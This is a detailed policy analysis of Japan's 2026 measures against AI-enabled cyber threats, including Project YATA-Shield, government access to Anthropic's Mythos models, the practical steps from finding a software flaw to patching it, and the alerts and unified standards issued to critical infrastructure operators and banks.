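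Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the cloud company Sakura Internet, warned that AI was finding unknown bugs in firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, and attacking them within tens of minutes of the firmware's release. He said human defenders could hardly keep up, and he wanted the state to decide how to use AI in cyberspace, including for active cyber defence. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC said in a written comment that any system for sharing information about AI risks should draw on lessons from how existing cybersecurity systems had developed, without duplicating them.

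Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, had more visible influence on the text. He argued that the government should keep improving the AI Act, collect information from Japan and abroad in one place, and give ministries a clear policy for reviewing their own rules. All three ideas appear in the June draft. He also pointed out that Article 16 relies on companies to provide information voluntarily, and asked how the government could make its requests and advice more effective. The drafters were more cautious on this point, promising to carry out Article 16 studies "in a more agile manner" but not proposing any power to compel an answer.

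Meanwhile, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an overview of its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) in April and the full English edition in May. The party announced that the era of agentic AI had begun, and described such AI much as the government later did. It also called for three shifts in thinking: from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty", from what AI can do to what only humans can do, and from a choice between more and less regulation to "Designing Trust". The government's revised plan similarly emphasises agentic AI, "AI Sovereignty", human abilities and trust.

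The party may have supplied some of this vocabulary, but members of the Expert Panel were using the same ideas in April, so the resemblance does not show who borrowed from whom. The source of the main cyber item is clearer, because the drafters cite Project YATA-Shield in it. The government published the draft plan 32 days after that package, which left little time to develop separate cyber measures.

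### The public comments and the June panel

The public could comment on the draft from Friday 19 June to Tuesday 23 June. The Japan Association of New Economy thought this period, which had only three working days, was far too short. The government received about 9,000 comments. Three days after the deadline, officials gave the panel a new draft that they said took the comments into account.

Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the panel, suspected that AI bots had written many of the 9,000 comments. He said that mass posting by bots defeated the purpose of a consultation and could amount to obstructing the government's work, and he asked for countermeasures. The total is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people took part.

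At the 26 June meeting, Onoda said the comments mainly concerned how to achieve "trustworthy AI". Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, said most asked for more precise wording, reflected different understandings of the background or raised practical points. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo mentioned concerns about human rights and the environment. None of the three mentioned comments on cyber defence.

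Panel members made their own suggestions on cybersecurity. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, thought it was harsh to leave each company to work out which AI model was good enough to protect it. He wanted the government to test both the models and the weaknesses of Japan's own systems, and then publish technical guidance. Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies the information environment, asked the drafters to treat automated propaganda campaigns as being as great a security risk as autonomous cyberattacks. Naganuma called for deeper discussion of AI and cybersecurity as one subject.

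None of this changed the cyber items, which have the same wording in the Japanese drafts of 19 June and 10 July. Officials revised other parts of the plan in those three weeks. They added a measure on the unauthorised use of people's voices, rewrote the one on young users and adopted a different Japanese term for agentic AI. They also added a line about using several AI models to avoid depending on one country or company, which Ito had also recommended. The cyber items were probably harder to change because they summarised a package the government had already announced and other officials were carrying out.

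At the June meeting, Yutaka Matsuo, the panel's chair, announced a new working group on the rules for AI, citing the growing risks from AI and in cybersecurity. Ikegai had asked for such a forum, warning that a real review would have to look beyond the AI Act. Fukuoka asked for a session on progress when the government next revises the plan. Such a session would partly make up for the plan's lack of targets. The panel left the final wording to Matsuo and did not meet again before the Headquarters approved the plan on 10 July.

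### Claude Mythos and the words "frontier AI"

The plan does not name Claude Mythos. Jiji Press reported in June that the draft, with models such as Mythos "in mind", highlighted the risk of cyberattacks, and in July it mentioned the model's launch as part of the background to the revision. The prime minister's order in May supports this account of why officials were worried, but neither report says that the plan names the model. The government did name it in the May alert to infrastructure operators.

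The June draft and the draft that the Headquarters approved on 10 July both use the Japanese term 高性能AI, which means "high-performance AI". The government's English translation used that phrase in June but changed it to "highly capable frontier AI" in July. The new wording may give English readers a second false impression, that ministers narrowed the measures to the few most advanced models.

A measure on computer chips also suggests that the translators replaced the phrase throughout. In December the government promised research on "high-performance AI semiconductors". The July translation has "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors", which makes little sense as a description of chips. Officials did make some edits between 10 and 14 July, such as updating a passage about a privacy bill to cite it as an enacted law. They could also have changed the Japanese cyber items then, but a new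 translation is more likely.

The term "high-performance AI" allows officials to use any capable model they can get, while "frontier AI" suggests a small group of models, most of them American and some available only to selected customers. The National Cybersecurity Office told the panel in June that it was already using several models, chosen based on their performance, characteristics and risk of exposing sensitive information.

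## Finding and fixing software flaws with frontier AI

Most of the plan's cyber measures come from Project YATA-Shield, a package the government adopted on 18 May 2026. Ministries adopted it at their first joint meeting on cyber risks from AI (Sakamaki, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*, MLex, 2026). Senior officials from the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO), the police, the Financial Services Agency, the Digital Agency and the defence ministry attended (Jiji Press, *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

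YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also refers to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror in Japan's imperial regalia, because the NCO wants Japan to see the AI threat as accurately as a mirror would show it before responding. The office gave this explanation in material that the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reproduced.

### Nine measures in two groups

When Takaichi ordered protective measures on 12 May, she asked for work on two fronts. Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Kei Sato described them as the response of critical infrastructure operators and the removal of vulnerabilities, according to The Star's *Japan to urgently develop cybersecurity measures due to threats from advanced AI* (2026). The NCO divided its nine measures in much the same way. Five concern finding and fixing flaws:

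- closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and large technology companies;
- alerts to software vendors;
- technical support from Japan AISI;
- development of new technology;
- use of high-performance AI to strengthen the state's own cyber response.

The other four are for the organisations that run important systems:

- alerts to critical infrastructure operators;
- early work in finance, as a model for other sectors;
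- support for training specialists;
- action on the government's own information systems.

All nine are in item (v) of the plan's English translation. The plan also adds the task of inspecting critical systems across the government with frontier AI, a task that has no heading of its own in the package.

Ministers raised the package's standing again on 31 July, when the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters adopted an annual programme, "Cybersecurity 2026". YATA-Shield is one of the programme's two top priorities for the year. The other is the cybersecurity part of the government's growth strategy, which also includes carrying out YATA-Shield, as the lawyers Wataru Shimizu and Masato Ishikawa (清水・石川, 2026) explain in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*.

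### How Japan gained access to Claude Mythos Preview

The measure on foreign cooperation produced the first visible result. The NCO was in contact with the US government and Anthropic while preparing the package, according to a Japanese report relayed by PulseAugur. In mid-May the Japanese government was negotiating with Anthropic for access to the model, according to Kyodo News, as relayed in VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*.

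The two countries' finance ministries settled the matter. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, described how at a press conference late on 2 June, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had visited Tokyo about three weeks earlier and told her that access would take about two weeks. It took three, which satisfied Katayama. She assumed that American officials had first needed to resolve difficult questions about classified information and defence. She added that Anthropic was a private company "at least in principle", even if the US government was taking a leading role.

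Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos that day, Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. Hisashi Matsumoto, the cybersecurity minister, called the news "a major step forward" on 3 June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

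Katayama would not name the institutions or say how many there were. She said any fees were a matter between private companies and the government was paying nothing towards them. She also said Japan now had access to the model, but she had not heard when technical work would start.

She said finance came first because banks constantly make instant payments across borders and because every country licenses its banks, which gives governments a reason to discuss them with each other. Japan had also put other critical infrastructure on its list, and she understood that Anthropic's expansion covered such sectors. The government did not disclose whether any Japanese company outside finance had received access. On 3 June, after meeting Anthropic executives, Masaaki Taira of the ruling party urged the government to consider how to extend access to critical infrastructure.

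Katayama said that OpenAI had already given Japan access to another model, GPT-5.5, whose abilities are comparable, and that work with it was under way. Three days later, Asia News Network reported only that OpenAI had signalled that it intended to supply a leading model. The two accounts may refer to different versions, since OpenAI also has GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted version for verified users. There is less evidence of an agreement with Google, which PulseAugur lists only among the companies in discussions with the government, along with Microsoft and OpenAI.

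### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Access to a model helps with only the first part of the work. Suppose several ministries exchange documents through the same commercial file-transfer program, and a flaw in it lets an outsider read the files without a password.

A model first has to find the flaw. The NCO might run the model during an inspection, or the vendor might run one on its own code. To search thoroughly, the model needs the program's source code, or at least a copy of the program that it can safely attack. The vendor usually holds the code, and a ministry may have no right to pass it to an American AI company. The NCO considers the risk of exposing sensitive information when it selects models, so it may not be able to use the strongest model on the most sensitive system.

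Katayama expected banks to face a similar difficulty. She thought only companies such as Microsoft and Apple could do all their testing themselves. The vendors that built the banks' systems would have to take part, she thought, because the banks had not written all their own code. She considered this more important than when access began.

People then have to check the model's reports. They try to reproduce the attack on a test copy of the program, work out whether an outsider could reach the vulnerable part, and judge how much damage an attack would do. Software can automate some of this, but a specialist still has to decide which reports are urgent. Japan has too few such specialists, and a model can produce reports much faster than they can read them, so a report of a serious flaw may sit unread behind many trivial ones.

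Once they have confirmed the flaw, somebody has to tell the vendor. If a contractor built the system for a single ministry, the ministry can tell the contractor directly. A product with many customers needs more care, because anyone who learns of the flaw before there is a patch could exploit it. Japan has had an official channel for such reports since July 2004. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the public body that houses Japan AISI, receives them, and JPCERT/CC coordinates with those involved until publication. The arrangement rests on a notice from the industry ministry, and IPA describes it in its quarterly report *ソフトウェア等の脆弱性関連情報に関する届出状況* (2026). A vendor that is slow to reply can delay the process. If the flaw is in a component that several products share, their makers also have to agree on a publication date.

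The vendor then writes the patch. In May the government asked vendors to use high-performance AI to find and reduce flaws before releasing a program, and after release to track newly discovered flaws, write patches early and deliver them to customers quickly. The NCO's summary of the alert contains no deadlines. A large vendor can use AI to help write the patch as well as find the flaw, but it still has to check that the patch does not break something else. A small vendor may have only a few programmers who know the product, and they may already be busy with the next version.

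Patches protect government systems only once they are installed, and the NCO asked the head of each government body to take charge of this. Officials should know what software they have, apply patches promptly or reduce the risk in some other way, and redesign their patch management procedures where necessary. Each body is to check its own progress, and the NCO carries out audits. These checks give the measure on government systems more force than the alert to vendors, because an auditor can check whether a ministry has installed a particular patch.

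Installation can still take weeks. Officials may not know which of their systems contain the program, particularly if a contractor included it as one of many components. They also have to test the patch and find a time to interrupt the service. Katayama noted that Japan makes relatively wide use of on-premises systems, which run on an organisation's own equipment. A cloud provider can update a service for all its customers at once, but each customer has to patch on-premises software separately.

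A recent example of this last step involves PHP, a programming language used for many websites. On 21 October its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, as EconoTimes reported in *Japan Plans AI Cybersecurity Team After Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). Everyone who ran an affected website then had to install the fixes.

### Why finding can outrun fixing

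In their April post on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. This was partly because the model had found them within a few weeks, leaving maintainers little time to respond.

By early October, the number of verified vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing had grown to more than 129,000, according to Mimura (三村, 2026) in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*. Many were probably in the partners' own software, which a company can repair without telling the public, so the total does not show how many remain unfixed. Someone still has to fix each flaw and test the fix, and finding flaws faster does not speed up that work.

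Japan's vulnerability reporting system received 19,859 reports about software products and web applications between July 2004 and the end of 2025, or roughly 920 a year, according to an IPA study group's *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会 報告書* (2026). At that rate, the vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing would amount to about 140 years of reports. Most will never go through the Japanese system because they are in software maintained outside Japan, but Japanese vendors and inspectors now have similar tools.

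The study group published its report in March, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. It examined the problems that software developers and their customers have in dealing with flaws, and wrote a guide for each so that they could act separately or, when necessary, together. This guidance is useful to a vendor that has never handled a report of a flaw, but it does not give the vendor more programmers.

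The government foresaw part of this problem. In the joint alert of 18 May, officials told operators to plan for flaws being found and fixed faster and in larger numbers. YATA-Shield also calls for a risk-based approach, which means first fixing the flaws that attackers are most likely to use or that would do the most harm. This is sensible when nobody can fix everything, but it leaves unfixed a growing number of known flaws that vendors have judged less urgent. Attackers may combine several of them into something serious, as Claude Mythos Preview did with Linux. Records of these flaws also become a target, since a thief who stole a list of unpatched flaws in government systems would have little need to search for them.

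Finding flaws faster is therefore most useful to an organisation that can already fix them quickly. A ministry with a long backlog of fixes might do more good by spending the same money on an inventory of software, a test system or a maintenance contract that allows urgent updates. The plan treats discovery and correction as a single goal but does not say how the government should divide its effort between them.

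### What is known about the government's own systems

Japan had had access to Claude Mythos Preview for a little over three weeks when the NCO told the Expert Panel on 26 June that work on government systems had begun. The NCO did not say that it was running the model on those systems. Matsumoto's office had earlier described a plan for the NCO to work with companies and IT firms to correct programs, and PulseAugur similarly described officials using the new access while consulting vendors.

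Progress since then is hard to judge. Shimizu and Ishikawa's September account of "Cybersecurity 2026" lists what the government intends to do under YATA-Shield but gives no figures for systems inspected, flaws found or patches installed. The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, because naming a system with an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but totals would reveal much less. If the NCO published how many serious flaws the inspections had found and how long ministries took to fix them, outsiders could tell whether the measure was working.

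American officials have disclosed slightly more about a similar exercise. On 23 June a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on 11 June, saying that the model broke into almost all of them within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment, according to the Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Warner's account was second-hand, and he gave few details about how the test worked or whether anyone was defending the systems. If he is roughly right, Japanese inspectors should expect to find serious flaws too, and the number of repairs will matter more than the number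 of inspections.

On 4 November iTnews reported in *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* that Japan would also ask American AI companies for early information about software flaws. Japan can use a model to search the systems it chooses, but if an American company finds a flaw in a product that Japanese ministries use, the ministries may not learn of it until the vendor publishes a patch. Earlier warning would let them restrict access to the product or prepare to update it. But more people would know about the flaw before it was patched, so American companies have a reason to be cautious.

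The industry ministry also planned to set up a team of experts by the end of November to use AI to search for weaknesses, in cooperation with AI developers from friendly countries, according to the Associated Press article *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (ABC News, 2026).

### Research on Japanese tools

YATA-Shield's measure on technology development aims to make AI better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The state was already funding related research. An April 2026 outline from the Cabinet Office of Japan, *先進的サイバー防御機能・分析能力強化*, covers AI that searches for vulnerabilities, AI that tests and improves an organisation's defences, and a framework for simulated attacks on industrial control systems. Researchers are also to develop ways to collect and analyse the firmware of internet-connected devices, so that officials can see where the risks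 lie.

The outline also includes a Japanese platform for sharing security information, which would use generative AI models made in Japan. Sorting reports, translating warnings and matching them to the software an agency owns is easier than finding new flaws in an operating system, so a model for this work doesn't need to be the best in the world. Japan could run it without sending sensitive information abroad. It might also shorten the later steps of repair, where much of the delay arises.

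The outline is older than YATA-Shield, so the package may largely have absorbed research the government already planned to fund. Research programmes also progress more slowly than AI models do. The government has to use existing models for the inspections it wants to carry out now.

### Sovereignty and American models

The Second AI Basic Plan warns against excessive dependence on any one country or company. It calls for Japan to have more control over its computing power, data and models in government, defence and critical infrastructure, and to be able to keep operating when supplies are disrupted. Yet the two models that Katayama named for cyber defence, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, come from American companies, and Japan needed help from the US Treasury to get Claude Mythos Preview.

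On 9 June, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 and a limited version of it for general use, Claude Fable 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to prevent all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic did not think the government's security concern justified the order, but it complied by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans. Neither was back by 17 June, according to Nitta and Tanabe (新田・田邉, 2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research, in *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*. They attributed the order to the Trump administration's fear that AI would soon perform well enough to directly affect national security.

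A group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were the first customers to regain Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 27 June, Japanese time, that the US government would let it restore their access, according to PC Watch's *Claude Mythos 5が米一部企業で利用可能に。Fable 5の一般再開はまだ* (2026). Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public.

None of these reports shows that Japan's inspections stopped. The order applied to the two new models, and Japan had received access to the older Claude Mythos Preview. But the US government had shown that it could cut foreign users off from an American model within days of its release. Attackers who had obtained a comparable model elsewhere would not have been interrupted. More than 100 cybersecurity experts similarly wrote to the Trump administration that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that it was dangerous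 to take them from defenders without good reason.

Access later widened. Mimura reported that by October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with advanced cyber capabilities to organisations that passed its checks. The programme has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized (a red team plays the attacker to test a system). A Japanese organisation that wants these capabilities still depends on Anthropic's approval and on US policy.

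The plan's main answer is for government bodies to manage and coordinate several models, so that work can continue if a supplier fails. It cites GENAI, the government's internal AI service, as an example. In inspections, a second model may also find flaws that the first one missed. Using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI would protect the NCO against a dispute with either company, a technical failure or a sudden price rise, but not against a US order that covered every leading American model.

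Taira thinks Japan cannot do without the large American companies and should bargain for a secure place among their trusted partners. "We must involve Big Tech," he said in his Jiji Press interview in May. He thought Japan would have more negotiating power if it worked with like-minded countries. The plan's drafters have a related idea they call strategic indispensability. If other countries need Japanese semiconductors, equipment and materials to build their AI systems, they have a reason not to cut Japan off.

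Taira was confident partly because his party had spent three and a half years building relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and because Japan had avoided the extensive regulation of the European Union. The second reason now looks weaker. Anthropic decided to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency to Project Glasswing at almost the same time as Japan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Light regulation may have helped Japan in other ways, but it did not get the Japanese government admitted noticeably earlier than the EU agency.

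The plan's other answer is domestic development, but Japanese models are a long way from replacing the American ones. The plan calls for better Japanese models and for their active use in GENAI, but it includes no test of how well they find or repair vulnerabilities. It also acknowledges that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in private investment in AI. In the British institute's tests and Epoch AI's estimates, American companies made the leading models and Chinese companies made the open-weight models closest behind, which gives some idea of the gap.

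Japan's industrial strategy may not close that gap even if it succeeds, because it concentrates on vertical AI for particular industries and physical AI for machines. Anthropic attributed the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview to general ability in programming and reasoning, which requires a different and very expensive kind of model. A specialised Japanese system for security work could still be valuable, particularly for checking reports and preparing patches, but it would probably have to build on a strong general model developed elsewhere.

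Depending on an American model does less harm in inspections than in a service that must run every day. If the NCO lost access to the model, the patches that ministries had already installed would keep working. A two-week break would matter little, but the harm would be great after a year because new software and new attack methods would gradually make the last inspection out of date.

A downloaded open-weight model could partly make up for a long interruption in access, because no company or government can switch off the copy. The NCO could run it on its own machines and keep sensitive code in Japan. By Epoch AI's October estimate, it would be about half a year behind the best closed models. But the most capable open-weight models for cyber work are Chinese, and Taira has warned against being overtaken by AI from countries that do not share Japan's values. Officials would have to decide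 whether to trust such a model's results, even if it never connected to the internet. The AI Basic Plan supports open-weight models as part of Japan's AI industry, but it does not mention keeping one in reserve for inspections.

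## What critical infrastructure operators are asked to do

Companies, hospitals and local governments run most of the systems that daily life in Japan depends on. The state cannot patch those systems itself, so it has asked the operators to prepare for attacks that use AI. Nine government bodies sent them a joint alert on 18 May 2026, and on 31 July ministers adopted common standards that address many of the same topics.

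### The sectors

The 15 critical infrastructure sectors are information and communications, finance, aviation, airports, railways, electricity, gas, government services, medicine, water, logistics, chemicals, credit cards, petroleum and ports. The July standards add postal services as a sixteenth from October.

The joint alert was also meant for industry associations, defence manufacturers and companies the government has designated under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. Some large companies are in none of these groups. Food production, for example, is not a critical infrastructure sector, although a cyberattack on the frozen food maker Nichirei affected restaurant chains shortly before ministers met in July, according to Tuoitre News' *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection* (2026).

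### The alert point by point

Officials first asked executives to treat cybersecurity as an investment that reduces losses and that future business depends on. They also asked executives to decide how to handle the risks, set aside money and staff, and check that the work gets done.

A long list of basic controls followed. Ten days later the transport ministry gave its own operators plain examples of each in *ＡＩ性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). Operators should keep an up-to-date list of their equipment and data, and watch for unapproved devices. They should give users only the access they need and check their identity with more than a password. They should also store backups separately, practise restoring them, and find out how well their contractors protect themselves. The ministry also warned that a contractor's laptop or a memory stick can carry malicious software into a network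 that has no internet connection.

Officials took a more demanding idea from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. During an attack, an operator should be able to cut its links to outside networks, keep its service running, and repair the damaged systems before reconnecting. A railway that relies on a cloud service to assign its train crews would need another way to assign them, and staff who had practised it.

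The alert is part of Project YATA-Shield, which also calls for several layers of defence. If an attacker uses a flaw to get past a login page, a divided network may still keep them away from the control systems, and monitoring may reveal the intrusion. In the alert, officials recommended "zero trust", a design in which a system keeps checking every user and device, including those already inside the network.

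They also recommended that operators use high-performance AI to detect threats, respond to incidents and find vulnerabilities, but warned that confidential information could leak or that an AI provider could use it for training.

Officials asked operators to deal quickly with new security flaws and to look again at known flaws they had not patched. If there are too many to handle, an operator should consider how much damage each flaw could do, how likely attackers are to use it and how patching it would affect the service. Officials recommended agreeing on a procedure in advance, because a decision to interrupt a service involves more than the security team.

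Finally, operators should report incidents, and signs of a possible incident, to the ministry in charge of their sector. The ministry passes the report to the NCO, which combines information from all the sectors and warns others. A report of an attack on a gas company could then alert a water company that uses the same software, but only if each office passes it on quickly. Officials also asked operators to consult the police.

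### Requests and duties

Hardly any of this is compulsory. The wording of the alert ranges from requests to suggestions, and different laws stand behind different points.

| Point in the alert | Wording | Legal duty behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership by executives | Request | General duty to make efforts |
| Basic controls | Request, with checks through ministries | General duty, plus the rules of some sectors |
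| Fast patching by risk | Request | General duty, plus the rules of some sectors |
| Zero trust, threat hunting, AI in defence | Recommendation | General duty only |
| Training courses | Suggestion | General duty only |
| Reporting incidents | Request | Binding on designated operators from 1 October 2026 |

Operators' general duty comes from Article 6 of the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, which requires them to make voluntary and active efforts to secure their systems and to try to cooperate with government measures. Article 5 places a somewhat firmer duty on local governments, which must draw up and carry out their own measures, as the interior ministry explains in *重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準への対応について* (2026). Neither article sets a deadline for installing patches.

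The binding duties in the last row come from the 2025 law on active cyber defence. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) writes in *能動的サイバー防御法の全体像と上場会社の実務対応* that designated operators must register their important computers and report certain intrusions.

Banks already had more obligations than most other operators. They report system failures and cyber incidents to their regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which in August proposed moving these reports to forms shared across government, according to IBA Japan (2026). The FSA also inspects banks and has a detailed cybersecurity guideline that separates "fundamental" measures from "recommended" ones. A bank that ignored the May alert would therefore have to explain why to the FSA.

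### Which flaws to fix first

By mid-November 2026, software makers and researchers worldwide had recorded over 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or roughly 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. That share has hardly changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

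Suppose that 2% of the recorded flaws are in products a railway company uses and, for simplicity, that each patch fixes one flaw. By mid-November the company has had to consider 2,000 flaws, or about 44 a week. Its staff can test and install ten patches a week, or about 450 over the same period.

If the 1.4% rate holds for this company, attackers exploit 28 of its 2,000 flaws. Staff who chose patches at random would fix about six of the 28. If they knew in advance which 28 to fix, they could fix them all in less than three weeks' work. With risk-based patching, staff try to get closer to the second result by predicting which flaws attackers will exploit.

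The usual guide is a score from 0 to 10 for how severe a flaw is, known as CVSS. Imagine that the company learns of three flaws on the same day:

- One scores 9.8 and is in a program on an internal server that only three administrators can reach.
- One scores 6.5 and is in the software of the public booking website. Working attack code is already circulating.
- One scores 8.1 and is in the control room. Installing the patch would mean stopping the trains for a night.

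Under a risk-based approach, staff would deal with the booking website first, because anyone on the internet can attack it and some people already know how. The control room comes next. The company could restrict access to it at once and install the patch on a night when few trains run. The internal server can wait for the regular update, even though it has the highest score.

The Financial Services Agency's *Request Regarding Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) contains the most detailed Japanese advice on such choices, written for banks. The regulator warns that attackers increasingly exploit flaws with low severity scores too, and will probably do so more with frontier AI. It therefore asks banks to judge each flaw by its likely effect on their own services.

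The choice is harder when attackers work quickly. In the example, attackers exploit one of the company's flaws about every eleven days. If they needed a month to turn a newly published flaw into an attack, the staff could wait to see which flaws attack code appeared for and patch only those, and ten patches a week would be more than enough. If attackers need two days, the staff must pick ten of the 44 flaws almost as soon as they are published, without waiting for that evidence. Even a correct choice fails if the next maintenance period is five days away.

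The Financial Services Agency (FSA) asks banks to do less testing before installing a patch, within reason. It admits that this may cause more system failures and wants top executives to understand the trade-off. An untested patch may bring down a bank's cash machines, but testing it for two weeks may leave the bank open to attack during that time.

If a bank can't patch in time, the regulator suggests a "virtual patch", a network filter that blocks traffic aimed at a particular flaw. The filter protects only against traffic that passes through it, and a new variant of the attack may get past it. As a last resort, executives should be ready to suspend a service before anyone attacks it, and decide in advance what would justify doing so.

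The 1.4% is an average, so an operator's own risk may differ. Attackers prefer widely used, internet-facing products, so a company with many of these will have a higher share. The figure also leaves out attacks nobody has noticed, and attackers may still exploit flaws published only in November.

### The trial in finance

The FSA's request came out of the government's trial in finance. After a meeting of regulators and bank chiefs on 24 April, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced a working group on 12 May. Osamu Terai, the chief information security officer of Mizuho Financial Group, chaired the 36-member group, Okasaka of Reuters reported. Its members were to discuss what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend against attacks, and how to cope if the defences fail.

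The group met on 14 May. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) lists members including the three largest banks, two internet-based banks, the stock exchange group, and associations of insurers, securities firms and small lenders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also took part, as did Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data, Japanese companies that build and maintain systems for others.

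The FSA keeps the details of the discussions secret, so outsiders have to judge the group mainly by the request that followed on 22 May, which the Bank of Japan also signed. It contains nine measures and gives about one month as a general guide for acting on them. The FSA calls it a "request", though Global Finance's *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* calls it a "directive".

Several of the measures for banks are more specific than anything in the alert to all operators. Banks should first identify their most important services, beginning with those that customers reach over the internet, such as online banking. On those systems they should close unneeded network ports, remove spare administrator accounts, install overdue patches and replace products that no longer receive any. They should also move staff from other IT projects to patching and check that their maintenance contracts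 cover urgent patches at night and on holidays.

The FSA foresaw that if many banks need patches in the same week, they will all call on the same few contractors. It asks each bank to confirm that its contractor has enough people and to plan for delays, including deciding which risks it will accept while it waits. No bank can solve the problem alone, because a contractor can honestly assure each bank that it has enough people and may still run short when they all call at once. The working group, where banks and contractors meet, is a better place to deal with this than separate contracts.

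The trial has also given the largest banks access to AI models. According to Global Finance, Katayama announced in June that Mizuho, MUFG and SMBC had become eligible to use advanced AI tools, including Google's. OpenAI had promised some Japanese banks its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Small lenders received the request too. On 4 June the Financial Services Agency (FSA) explained it to the association of credit cooperatives, which lend mostly to small businesses and local residents, according to the FSA's record of the meeting, *業界団体との意見交換会において金融庁が提起した主な論点* (2026). In its *Analytical Report on IT Resilience in the Financial Sector* (2026), published in July, the FSA told financial institutions to assume that some incidents will occur despite their precautions, and promised to help with information, guidance and exercises.

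Under YATA-Shield, other sectors are to follow the example of finance, but the package summary reproduced by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gives no date. In its briefing of 28 May, six days after the request to banks, the transport ministry passed on the general alert with helpful examples, but it gave no time frame and did not ask operators to check whether their contractors had enough staff.

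Much of the banks' list would suit a port or a gas company with few changes, but the method of producing it may be harder to copy. The FSA could gather the main banks, their contractors and the AI developers within three weeks of the first meeting, and it can check the results through inspections. Local governments run most water services, and they have less money for technology and no single regulator like the FSA. Suspending a service is also more realistic for an online bank than for an emergency ward.

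### Training

All these measures require people who can assess a flaw or investigate an intrusion, and Japan has too few of them. In the alert, officials pointed operators to two existing programmes. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology runs CYDER, a practical exercise in responding to cyberattacks. The Information-technology Promotion Agency runs a programme for future leaders of security work in industry.

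On 31 July the government added plans to use mock attacks and other methods to help companies in energy, transport, logistics, communications and finance develop specialists, Tuoitre News reported. The annual programme "Cybersecurity 2026" also includes training for companies' security staff and young engineers, and better teaching at universities.

Training is probably the slowest of the measures to take effect. The FSA told banks that they could not realistically expand their IT resources much in the short term, and advised them to move existing staff to the most important systems. Courses also take staff away from patching, which is a real problem for an operator with two specialists.

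### The unified standards of 31 July

Until this year, the government relied on an action plan that encouraged operators to improve security voluntarily. Shimizu and Ishikawa describe three weaknesses in it. Standards varied between sectors and companies. The government had listed the sectors but not the operators, which made it hard to check any operator's progress. And the plan did not cover some companies that the government had designated as important to economic security.

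The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, the ministers' body for cyber defence, adopted unified standards on 31 July to correct this. They rest on Article 26 of the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, while the action plan rests on Article 14 and continues alongside them. They took this route to reach operators:

1. The headquarters sets out what every sector's safety standards should contain.
2. Each ministry draws up a plan about once a year for the sectors it oversees, and identifies the operators that the plan covers.
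3. Ministries and industry associations write the common requirements into the safety standards of each sector.
4. Operators follow the standards of their own sector, and the ministry reviews the results and adjusts its plan.

The common requirements cover management, knowing one's systems and risks, protection, detection, and response and recovery. They repeat most of the basic controls in the May alert. Another heading covers changes in technology, including faster and larger attacks that use AI.

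The standards therefore bind ministries more directly than companies. In sectors where a ministry licenses and inspects companies, it can use those powers to support the standards. In other sectors, operators have only the general duty to make efforts. Identifying operators by name may matter more than any single requirement, because a ministry can ask a named company what it has done.

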